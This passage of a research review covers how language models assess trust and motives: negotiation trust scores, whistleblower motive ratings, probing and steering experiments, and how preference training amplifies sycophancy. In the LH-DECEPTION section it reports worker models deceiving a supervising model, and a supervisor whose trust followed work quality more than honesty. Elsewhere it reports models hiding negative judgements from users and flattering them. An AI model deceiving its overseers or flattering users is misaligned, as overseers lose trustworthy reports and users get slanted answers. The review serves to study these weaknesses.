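One method of rating gives a rare view of good and bad evidence separately. After each game, the model counted good and bad observations of every party, such as a confirmed compromise or an unexplained reversal, and a program calculated trust:

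trust = (G + 1) / (G + B + 2)

G and B are running totals of good and bad evidence. Both shrink by 10% after each game, and the new game adds one unit, which the program divides between them in proportion to the model's counts. (A game with no observations adds nothing.)

Under this method, trust in honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. Sarker and colleagues explain that the agents reported far less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about honest parties. This may reflect the instructions rather than leniency, because agents were told not to count firmness or rejected offers as bad evidence on their own, and a saboteur can block a deal mostly by rejecting offers. The formula also gives a good and a bad observation equal weight, so a party with one of each in every game stays at exactly 0.5. If sabotage reveals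 more about trustworthiness than compromise does, that score is too high even if the model counts accurately.

Trust can recover slowly without any bias, since this happens under the same formula, which treats good and bad evidence alike. After five entirely good games, trust stands at 0.84. One entirely bad game lowers it to 0.70, and returning to 0.84 takes seven more good games, compared with the original five.

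When agents chose their own criteria, they reported giving 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction. The researchers conclude that models reward cooperation more than they penalise rejection. But a low consistency score can also count against a party, and the weights are self-reported, so they may not match how the models judged.

Agents that Sarker and colleagues had instructed to bargain hard often saw the saboteur's constant rejections as reassuringly predictable, while more accommodating agents saw them as inflexible. In one condition, Grok's hard bargainers rated their trust in the saboteur at 0.56 on average, and its accommodating agents rated theirs at 0.31. Each party always had the same bargaining role, so the parties' interests may explain part of the difference. But if the roles caused it, the two groups differed in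 what they thought a rejection revealed (the likelihood ratio), rather than in how much weight they gave the evidence.

### When the bad evidence is deceit

In *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model supervises another whose reports may be false. The worker model carries out 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, with up to three attempts at each, and events such as an investor's ultimatum sometimes put it under pressure. The supervisor, GPT-5 Mini, reviews each attempt and updates three scores between −1 and 1, all starting at 0: trust in the worker's honesty, satisfaction with the work, and comfort with the relationship. Afterwards a separate auditor, GPT-5, reads the full record and marks which interactions were deceptive. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 155 rounds (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is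 chance).

The supervisor placed less trust in models that deceived more often. Across the 11 models tested, average trust score and deception rate correlated at −0.80. Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived in 25% of interactions and had an average trust score of 0.46, while DeepSeek V3-0324 deceived in 79% and scored −0.90. A model acting as supervisor can therefore respond to dishonesty, at least over a long series of reports.

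However, trust followed satisfaction much more closely than it followed honesty. The models' average trust and satisfaction scores had a correlation of 0.99. For example, gpt-oss-120b deceived more often than GPT-4o (76% against 64%), but the supervisor trusted it much more (−0.18 against −0.75) and was more satisfied with its work (0.31 against −0.18). Claude Sonnet 4 deceived least often but earned less trust than o3, which deceived about twice as often and did work the supervisor preferred.

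This could have several causes. The supervisor wrote all three scores in a single response, so one could easily have influenced the others. Its instructions also said that deception should reduce satisfaction and that consistently poor work could reduce trust. The supervisor could still separate trust from satisfaction in some cases. When one worker refused to deceive but made several citation errors, the supervisor raised its trust score and slightly lowered its satisfaction score. But the averages give little sign that it judged integrity separately from ability, so a worker that writes false reports well could benefit.

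The study can't show whether the supervisor updated asymmetrically, because Xu and colleagues report trust averaged over each run, not the change after each honest or deceptive report. They also told the supervisor that trust might be difficult to recover after serious or repeated deception, and that a long period of honesty could restore it. If the scores fell quickly and recovered slowly, the supervisor might only have been following these instructions. A useful follow-up would remove them and record trust immediately before and after each lie, and after each honest report that followed.

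Models sometimes try to repair trust with words or compensation. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) told pairs of identical agents that one had exploited the other in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When the agents could attach compensation to an apology, both agents then cooperated in the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs, but not in the Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 pairs. The wronged agent's cooperation is at best indirect evidence of restored trust, because it may have cooperated for other reasons.

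## How much models trust at the start, and the motives they read into acts

Sarker and colleagues set every trust rating to start at 0.5 in their negotiation games. Without such a rule, a model vetting a stranger starts from its own prior level of trust, and it also has to guess why the stranger acted as they did. A generous assumption about either would make its verdict too favourable, even if its weights on good and bad evidence were both exactly 1. In most research on these assumptions, models judge people rather than AI agents.

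### What models expect from strangers

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) used the trust game to estimate models' prior trust. In this game, a player sends money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and chooses how much to give back. The paper measures trustworthiness as the share of the tripled money that the partner gives back.

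Yan and colleagues showed each model how much five partners had returned and asked it to predict the share that another partner would return. They used this prediction to generate five new results at random, showed the model these instead of the old ones, and asked again, for 30 rounds. Five results are limited evidence, so the model also relies on its own expectation, and its predictions move towards that expectation over the rounds. Suppose a model expects partners to return 40% and gives this expectation as much weight as the results it sees. If the first five partners return 80%, it will predict 60%. The next five will then return about 60%, so it will predict about 50%, then 45%, until its predictions settle around 40%. The researchers ran 270 of these chains for each of 20 models, starting from returns between 10% and 90%.

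In experiments with people, partners returned 37.2% on average, slightly more than the 33.3% at which the sender breaks even. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human returns, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people made. For some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the predictions formed two clusters, as though partners came in two types. Because the human figure is an average of actual returns rather than of people's expectations, it can be used to judge the models' accuracy. Compared with it, the 20 models show no common tendency to trust strangers too much.

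The prompt asked the model to imagine being a behavioural economist, so GPT-4.1 may have matched the human average partly because its training data described such experiments. The method also assumes that models update roughly as a Bayesian would. If a model gave stingy returns more weight than generous ones, it would settle below its true expectation, and this unequal weighting would look like low prior trust.

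Yan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 different descriptions of the sender. These are the average returns that their fitted equation implies:

| Description of the sender | Predicted share returned |
|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 18.4% |
| Competent but not warm | 20.1% |
| Warm but not competent | 34.5% |
| Warm and competent | 44.8% |

Describing the sender only as warm raised GPT-4.1's prediction of the partner's generosity by 16 percentage points. Describing the sender only as competent raised it by 2, though competence added 10 if the sender was also warm. This shows that GPT-4.1 expects people to treat a warm person better, but not that it expects a warm person to be more honest.

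In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) described the person the model had to trust as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' account. They ran 43,200 simulations with five models across five scenarios, including a decision about a loan. About 1,000 people made the same kinds of judgement.

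The models' trust, like people's, generally followed competence, benevolence and integrity, but the models reacted more strongly to the descriptions. Their ratings of people described as high and low differed by 3.58 points for competence, 3.29 for benevolence and 3.22 for integrity, compared with 1.57, 1.49 and 1.28 for human raters. The models also judged each quality more independently of the others than people did. They resembled people least in how they treated benevolence. In some cases, a person's age, religion or gender also affected the models' trust, especially in financial scenarios.

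Models can thus distinguish integrity from ability when a description names each one. The supervisor in *LH-DECEPTION* had the harder task of inferring both from a long record, and its trust and satisfaction scores rose and fell together. The gaps Lerman and Dover found between high and low descriptions don't reveal an asymmetry, because they don't show whether the good description raised trust more than the bad one lowered it.

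A model's questionnaire answers about its trust in another AI agent may also be a poor guide to how it will act. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) paired each of three models with a copy of itself. Before any conversation, Gemini 2.0 rated its partner's dependability slightly higher than GPT-4o did (58% of the maximum against 50%). But in a high-stakes investment game, Gemini scored only 33% and GPT-4o scored 71%. After a few friendly exchanges, the same arguments persuaded the models more easily. Across the experiments, questionnaire scores had either almost no relation or a strong negative relation to the behavioural measures. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high reported trust is partly due to models' tendency to give answers that please the questioner.

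### Why the assumed motive matters

People who judge an act usually also ask why someone did it. *How inferred motives shape moral judgements* (Carlson, Bigman and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that a possible selfish motive can make a helpful act look worse and that a principled motive can excuse a harmful one. This is reasonable, because the motive affects how much the act reveals about the person.

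Suppose an agent discovers that another agent is committing fraud. A trustworthy agent would report it out of duty 60% of the time and to damage a rival 1% of the time. An untrustworthy agent would report it out of duty 10% of the time and to damage a rival 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a report is 0.61/0.30, or about 2, so a judge who starts with 50% trust in the agent should end at 67%. If the judge also learned the motive, trust should rise to 86% for duty, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, and fall to 5% for wanting to damage a rival.

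A judge that never considered the hostile motive would go to 86% after any report. It would appear to have a w+ of 2.5 when measured against the correct ratio, although it weighs evidence perfectly and is wrong only about motives.

### What models think a whistleblower wanted

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story that leaves the motive open. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Respondents used scales from 1 to 6 to rate Bauer's moral character and how far Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone.

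The human ratings came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people. Five models answered as invented respondents with similar ages, genders and student status. The models largely reproduced the human ranking of Bauer's character across the four endings, but they rated Bauer's motives differently. On average, they rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher, but the wish to harm 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 points lower.

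The table shows how much each rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| Respondent | Concern for others | Wish to harm | Duty | Self-interest | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 | +1.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 | +2.61 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 | +2.27 |
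| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 | +2.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 | +1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 | +0.62 |

People thought that a doctor who reported fraud had a stronger sense of duty and more hostility towards someone, but no more concern for others. All five models took the report as a sign of concern for others. In three of them, the character rating also rose about twice as much as it did among people. These three models may have rated the doctor too highly for reporting, too low for staying silent, or both. The ratings can't separate these explanations because neither people nor models rated the doctor before learning what the doctor did.

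The models' ratings of Bauer's character were also less closely tied to how much hostility they attributed to Bauer. Among people, each extra point of attributed hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and in most it was close to zero. If the difference is real, a model could attribute hostility to someone and still not lower its trust by much. But many of the models' ratings were near the top of the scale, which can make the link look weaker than it is. The study also used a single story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis.

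More recent models show the same tendency. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated concern for others higher than people did (by 0.59 to 1.59 points) and the wish to harm lower (by 0.08 to 1.71 points). Their ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's, except when Bauer went to the newspaper, where they were higher.

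The models interpret motives charitably only in some cases. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, rated every motive lower than people did, including duty (by 0.37 points) and concern for others (by 0.85). It attributed less malice than people did whatever Bauer decided, but it attributed more concern for others only when Bauer spoke up. A model that judges this way might give an agent too much credit for reporting misconduct without being lenient towards one that stayed silent.

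### Internal judgement and stated rating

A model might give a low rating for hostility because it doesn't infer that Bauer wanted to do harm. Or it might infer this but leave it out of its answer, perhaps because its later training discouraged such accusations. Similarly, high ratings for duty and concern could reflect an internal judgement or something the model adds when it answers. Wu and Shi tried to tell these possibilities apart in Gemma 4 12B.

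The researchers wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, such as someone reporting something to a coach or a landlord. The versions differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. For each motive, the researchers trained a linear probe on Gemma's internal states as it read these texts, to distinguish texts that stated the motive from texts that didn't. For the wish to harm, they added texts that explicitly denied the motive, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting hostile words.

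Gemma then read the whistleblower story and a statement such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others". At the point where it was about to answer with a number from 1 to 6, Wu and Shi took two readings. One was the probe's reading of the internal state. The other was the model's rating, which they calculated as the average of the six numbers weighted by the probability Gemma gave to each. They put both readings on the same scale:

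score = (reading − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

A score of 1 therefore matches texts that state the motive outright, and a score of 0 matches texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of the wish to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. The model's answer overstates the motive relative to its internal state if the rating is higher than the probe's score, and understates it if the rating is lower.

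These are the results of a preregistered run with 200 new invented respondents for each ending:

| Motive | Bauer told the clinic: probe | Bauer told the clinic: rating | Bauer told the authorities: probe | Bauer told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
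| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma overstated both good motives, duty and concern for others. It rated duty higher than it did for texts that explicitly describe someone as acting from duty. For concern for others, the probe's reading of Gemma's internal state was close to its reading for texts about selfish people, but Gemma's ratings were three-quarters of the way to those for texts about people who wanted to help. The overstatement remained when Wu and Shi set the scale's zero point in two other ways.

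The bad motives had low scores on both measures. This suggests that Gemma had no strong suspicion of Bauer that its ratings failed to show, provided that the probe could have detected one. Stating in the story that Bauer wanted to harm the colleague raised the probe's score to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Bauer a reason for resentment raised the probe's score by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

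The evidence against suppression is still weaker than the evidence for overstatement. For the wish to harm, the rating was 0.12 to 0.15 below the probe's score. The 95% intervals for these differences include zero, but the estimates lie at the edge of their intervals, which suggests the resampling method used to compute them is biased. When the story stated the hostile motive outright, the rating was as low as 0.52 for one ending, although the probe's score was at least 0.90 for every ending. Gemma's ratings may therefore understate malice that the model clearly represents internally. The self-interest probe also seems to miss some of what affects the rating, because a sentence about a rivalry between the two doctors raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's score by only 0.03.

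All this internal evidence comes from one model with 12 billion parameters. Larger models give similar ratings but could compute them differently. Gemma's base version used so little of the rating scale that Wu and Shi could not tell whether later training had caused the pattern.

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) found clearer signs that models leave out negative judgements when talking to the person they are judging. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". When the user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models correctly identified whether the user was warm or cold only 48–52% of the time, which is about chance, because they mostly gave positive answers. When asked about the author of a quoted text, they were right 62–81% of the time. Linear probes of the models' internal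 states were right 80–90% of the time.

The probes were trained on many thousands of labelled messages, so their higher accuracy doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything. The difference between the two questions is better evidence, since the models had similar information about the user in both cases. It also fits *BayesBench*'s finding that models favoured a person more when talking with that person.

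### Motives in the model's own words

A rating question already mentions a hostile motive. To see whether Gemma would suggest one unprompted, Wu and Shi used a story from another published study. In the story, an insurance employee called Stephan either keeps quiet about colleagues who misled customers or reports them. In the original study, 201 people explained in their own words why he had done so. Gemma read the same story and completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending. The table shows how often the answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or take revenge on the colleagues.

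| Answers from | Kept quiet | Reported internally | Told the regulator | Told a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma, same story | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma, with an irrelevant sentence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma, with a grudge | 69% | 61% | 55% | 93% |

Gemma almost never suggested a hostile motive until the story supplied a reason for one, a grudge, and then it did so in most of its answers. The irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving an armchair at home had little effect, so the story's extra length can't explain the change. Gemma seems to start with a very low estimate of malice but revise it readily when given evidence, which looks more like a generous prior than a failure to learn from bad evidence. People never read the version with the grudge, so the experiment can't show whether Gemma revised its view by the right amount.

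The researchers kept only the first sentence of each completion, which might have left Gemma less room than people had to mention a secondary motive. In the ending where Stephan told the regulator, Gemma's answers did mention fewer motives in total than people's. But in the ending where he reported the misconduct internally, they mentioned about as many (roughly 1.7 per answer), and none of Gemma's was hostile.

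The results for good motives are less stable. People mentioned duty in 72–74% of their answers when Stephan reported internally or told the regulator, while Gemma mentioned it in 35%. Adding the sentence about the armchair raised Gemma's share to 72% when he reported internally but lowered it to 9% when he told the regulator. It also lowered Gemma's share from 25% to 2% when he told a newspaper.

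### Changing the internal state

Wu and Shi then altered Gemma's internal state to see whether its ratings would change. For each motive, they took the average internal state for texts that stated the motive and subtracted the average for texts that stated its opposite. They added a fraction of this difference to Gemma's internal state, or subtracted it, just before Gemma answered.

Gemma's average rating of the wish to harm reached the human level when the researchers added 0.88 of the difference for that motive, and its rating of self-interest did so at 0.92. Gemma had overrated concern for others, and subtracting 0.27 of the difference brought that rating down to the human level. These three ratings changed smoothly as the researchers increased the fraction. The duty rating hardly moved until they had subtracted 0.8 of the difference, and then it dropped steeply. It matched the human rating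 at 0.90 and was 0.80 points below it when they subtracted the full difference.

These results support the view that a weak internal signal keeps the ratings for hostile motives low, because strengthening the signal raises them. They don't provide a way to make a model more suspicious without distorting its other ratings. The change that corrected the rating for the wish to harm also raised the rating for self-interest, and it made Gemma overrate concern for others by 0.78 points instead of 0.53. Correcting the rating for duty lowered the rating for concern for others to 0.81 points below the human rating. None of the four changes reproduced the human ratings of all the motives together.

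Wu and Shi argue that the two biases need different remedies. A developer could correct an overstated motive by adjusting the model's answers, for example by calibrating them against human ratings. But this can't make the model form a suspicion it never had, and training it to mention malice more often might only add a second mismatch between its answers and its internal state.

### Whether the models are too charitable

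A model that agrees with people about motives may still be wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody can check what Bauer wanted, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis by Dungan, Young and Waytz of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees. Moral concerns mattered more to the decision to report wrongdoing than employees' feelings about their employer, fear of reprisal, or satisfaction with their recognition and rewards. If that is typical, anyone judging a whistleblower should usually expect good motives, and the models' low ratings for hostility could be more accurate than the human ones. But employees may not admit to spite in a survey, and a sincere whistleblower can also dislike the person they report.

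Gemma's ratings overstated the role of duty and concern for others in whistleblowers' motives, compared with its own internal judgement. This is a problem even if those motives are usually good, because a system that relied on the ratings would get a more favourable account of the whistleblower than that judgement supported.

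## Whether training on human preferences makes models too charitable

Wu and Shi couldn't tell whether later training had caused Gemma to overstate the whistleblower's virtue. RLHF could have this effect if people prefer answers that describe others favourably. Researchers have studied a related problem in much more detail, which is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The mathematics of how training strengthens sycophancy applies to any behaviour, so we can also use it to work out when RLHF would make a model too charitable.

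### How training amplifies a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin with the standard description of RLHF, in which the aim is a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model. A number β sets how much reward matters compared with staying close. For any prompt, the ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward r:

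new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour of interest and 0 if it doesn't, and write E[ ] for an average over the starting model's answers. Before training, the behaviour's rate is E[g]. After training, it is E[g × e^(βr)] / Z. Since Z is the same thing as E[e^(βr)], the old rate also equals E[g] × E[e^(βr)] / Z, and subtracting it from the new rate gives:

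change in rate = (E[g × e^(βr)] − E[g] × E[e^(βr)]) / Z

The top line is the covariance of g and e^(βr), so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in the starting model's high-reward answers. If β is small, answers with the behaviour only need to earn more reward on average than answers without it. If β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential magnifies them.

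The result is easier to use in odds. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among those that don't, then:

odds of the behaviour after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

These are the odds that the model gives a certain kind of answer, not the odds that an agent is trustworthy. If m₁/m₀ is 2, a behaviour that appeared in 30% of the starting model's answers will appear in 46% after training, but one that appeared in 1% will appear in only 2%. So when the starting model already gives the right answer almost every time, training has few wrong answers to amplify.

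The reward comes from people's comparisons. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Sycophantic answers therefore get a higher average reward than corrections if the log-odds of raters preferring them are positive on average. Corrections can get the higher average reward even if raters usually prefer sycophantic answers. Suppose raters choose the sycophantic answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring the sycophantic answer are then −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

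Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned predecessor.

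This is good evidence that optimising for human preferences can cause sycophancy. It also shows that the effect isn't automatic, since the correction received the higher reward on most prompts.

### From agreeing with users to speaking well of others

To apply the result to vetting, let g be 1 when a model judges an agent more favourably than the agent's record warrants. The algebra doesn't change, but whether such judgements earn more reward is an empirical question. Shapira and colleagues measured only agreement with users' false beliefs, so any claim about charity towards third parties is an extrapolation.

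Training on human preferences could plausibly make models too charitable. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that feel supportive or save the user's face, and this preference could extend to answers that are kind to people and agents outside the conversation. They also point out that a rater who shares the user's misconception will sincerely prefer an answer that agrees with it. Similarly, a rater who misses the misconduct in an agent's record would sincerely prefer a favourable verdict, so the problem should be worse for subtle misconduct than for an obvious lie.

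Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and a user who asks whether an absent agent is safe to rely on presumably wants to hear about its lies. If the user is angry with a colleague, the sycophantic answer is to judge the colleague harshly. RLHF might therefore make a model's trust in an agent depend on the user's attitude to that agent, without raising trust in general.

People can also prefer a kind tone without preferring a lenient verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had described a conflict online and asked whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote human comments to engage more thoughtfully with the asker's point of view, and kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time. The new versions nevertheless scored as more sycophantic on common measures of "social" sycophancy, such as validation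 and positivity. In an experiment with 200 people, rewritten human comments that still told the asker they were wrong scored 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale. For model-written comments, the gain was only 0.13 points.

So raters can reward warmth without rewarding leniency, but the experiment held the verdict fixed and can't show whether they would also have liked a softer one. Warmth and leniency may be hard to separate in training, because Isley and colleagues found that telling models to be more receptive could also make them more deferential. Having the model commit to its own judgement first largely prevented the added deference.

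Reward models can also acquire preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features of answers, such as wordiness and list formatting, that can mislead reward models. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. Reward models could come to favor charitable judgments in the same way, even if raters were neutral about them.

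A researcher could test this fairly easily by writing a fair verdict and an overly generous one on the same record, matching them for tone and length, and seeing which one gets higher scores from public reward models.

### Cues that sway tuned models but not base models

If RLHF causes a bias, the bias should be weaker in a model that hasn't had RLHF. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned versions of five models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. One cue was a remark by the user, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". The others included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of what the model had said earlier. The table shows how many times each model answered correctly without the cue but switched to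 the wrong answer the cue suggested.

| Model family | Switches: base version | Switches: tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cues. A model can only switch its answer on questions it first gets right, so these counts also depend on how much each version knows. Differences in knowledge can't explain most of the gap, at least for OLMo. Of the questions each version got right without the cue, the base version changed its answer on 5.3% and the instruction-tuned version on 57.7%.

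OLMo's developers released a version from each stage of training, which shows when the change happened. The largest jump came with instruction tuning, before the model had any preference training. The internal pattern that distinguished switching from resisting was also largely in place by then. In this model family, at least, most of the change came from learning from example answers. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because developers can take example answers from models that have already had preference training.

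These results support the hypothesis that preference training makes models defer to users, but not yet that it makes them too charitable. A tuned model that follows "I think the answer is C" might also follow "this agent seems fine to me", but it would presumably follow "I don't trust this agent" just as readily. The deference also doesn't come entirely from tuning, since the base models apparently encoded the user's opinion, though they rarely acted on it. When the user suggested an answer, the base models' internal states partly predicted whether the tuned version would adopt it. The prediction scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.54 when the suggestion was removed from the prompt. For the other cues, the difference was close to zero.

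All five models were small and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Gupta and colleagues report that in a pilot with reasoning, the internal pattern was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one they found without reasoning.

### Leniency that is already in the base model

When models evaluate someone's work, which is closer to vetting than answering a quiz is, the evidence does suggest that they are too charitable. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether machine learning research proposals were methodologically sound. It extracted 1,099 proposals from conference submissions, left out the results, and labelled each as weak or strong according to reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the strong proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones.

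The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so they may have labeled some proposals "weak" even though the plans looked fine. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak.

Ho and colleagues then compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used the standard prompt and a strict one, which told the model to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong.

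| Version | Prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Strong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Standard | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Tuned | Standard | 19.2% | 92.8% |
| Base | Strict | 98.7% | 3.4% |
| Tuned | Strict | 89.3% | 17.2% |

With the standard prompt, the base and preference-tuned versions of Qwen were equally lenient. If preference training had taught Qwen to approve weak work, the base version should have rejected more of it. With the strict prompt, both versions rejected nearly everything, and the tuned version performed slightly better.

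The leniency was partly a matter of the models' threshold for approval, since a single instruction moved it a long way. But both versions were also bad at telling weak proposals from strong ones. Under the standard prompt, each was only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a strong proposal as a weak one. GPT-5.4, at least, did catch blatant flaws. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when the researchers replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 strong proposals with ones from an unrelated field.

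The comparison's one serious weakness is the choice of Qwen. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Qwen was the only family whose base version followed misleading cues as readily as a tuned model. They note that Qwen 2.5's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. If the developers of Qwen3.5 did the same, its "base" version could have inherited leniency from models that had already had preference training. The base version's strong reaction to the strict prompt fits this explanation, since base models don't usually follow instructions so readily. Repeating the comparison with Llama or OLMo would be much more convincing.

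Other studies compare more model families, but the largest, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), doesn't measure optimism as its title suggests. It asked models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. Its optimism score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100. A model that gives 80% for success and 20% for failure therefore scores zero, however optimistic that forecast is, and a model that gives 60% for both scores +20. The paper's opening example, with success at 70% and failure at 15%, scores −15, which counts as pessimism.

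The score therefore measures whether a model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions. Tuning raised the score in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points. Tuning can thus shift a model's probabilities in opposite directions in different families, so results from Qwen or Llama alone can't be assumed to hold for models in general.

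Some gaps between judgement and action also exist before tuning. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a base model put 4.1 percentage points more probability on a wrongful option when it had to act than when it had to judge the same case. The paper treats this figure with caution because the prompt format suited the base model and its tuned version differently.

### Whether good news counts for more

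A lenient threshold would appear in the formula as high prior trust or generous reporting. Preference training might instead change the evidence weights, so that models update more on good evidence than on bad. Three studies are relevant, though none involves judging anyone's character.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Eight of nine tuned models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 or more at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only halfway to the bottom. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, rated gains more intensely only for amounts above about £2. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally.

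The base model Llama 3.1 405B showed the same asymmetry. Its fitted curves had a scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary because they had to use older data with slightly different prompts and had no tuned version of the same model for comparison. Still, the result suggests that preference training isn't the only source of the pattern. They propose that a model could also learn the imbalance from ordinary text, because people use positive words more often than negative ones.

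The asymmetry also depended on how the researchers asked. When two of the tuned models rated all the outcomes together, the asymmetry disappeared in GPT-5 Nano and slightly reversed in Kimi K2.5. In choices between a gamble and a sure amount, most models weighted gains and losses about equally. Because the asymmetry faded when models could compare outcomes, it looks more like a result of how they use the rating scale than a stable preference for good news.

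An older experiment found a much larger asymmetry in learning. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Claude v1.3, an early chat model, chose repeatedly between slot machines. The researchers described its learning with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate was 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. If the model's estimate for a machine was 25 cents, a 50-cent payout would raise it to about 47 cents, while no payout would lower it only to about 22 cents.

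This positivity bias depended on who was choosing. In another version of the task, some results came from machines that "someone else played". The model still learned more from its own good results than from its own bad ones (learning rates of 0.35 and 0.08), but for the other player's results, a single learning rate for good and bad fitted best. A model that reads another agent's record is also an observer, and the asymmetry was absent when the model was observing.

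The researchers also trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of task, with no human feedback and only the points they won as reward. These networks developed the same pattern, including the even-handed treatment of other players' results, so the asymmetry can arise without preference training. Claude v1.3 is several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

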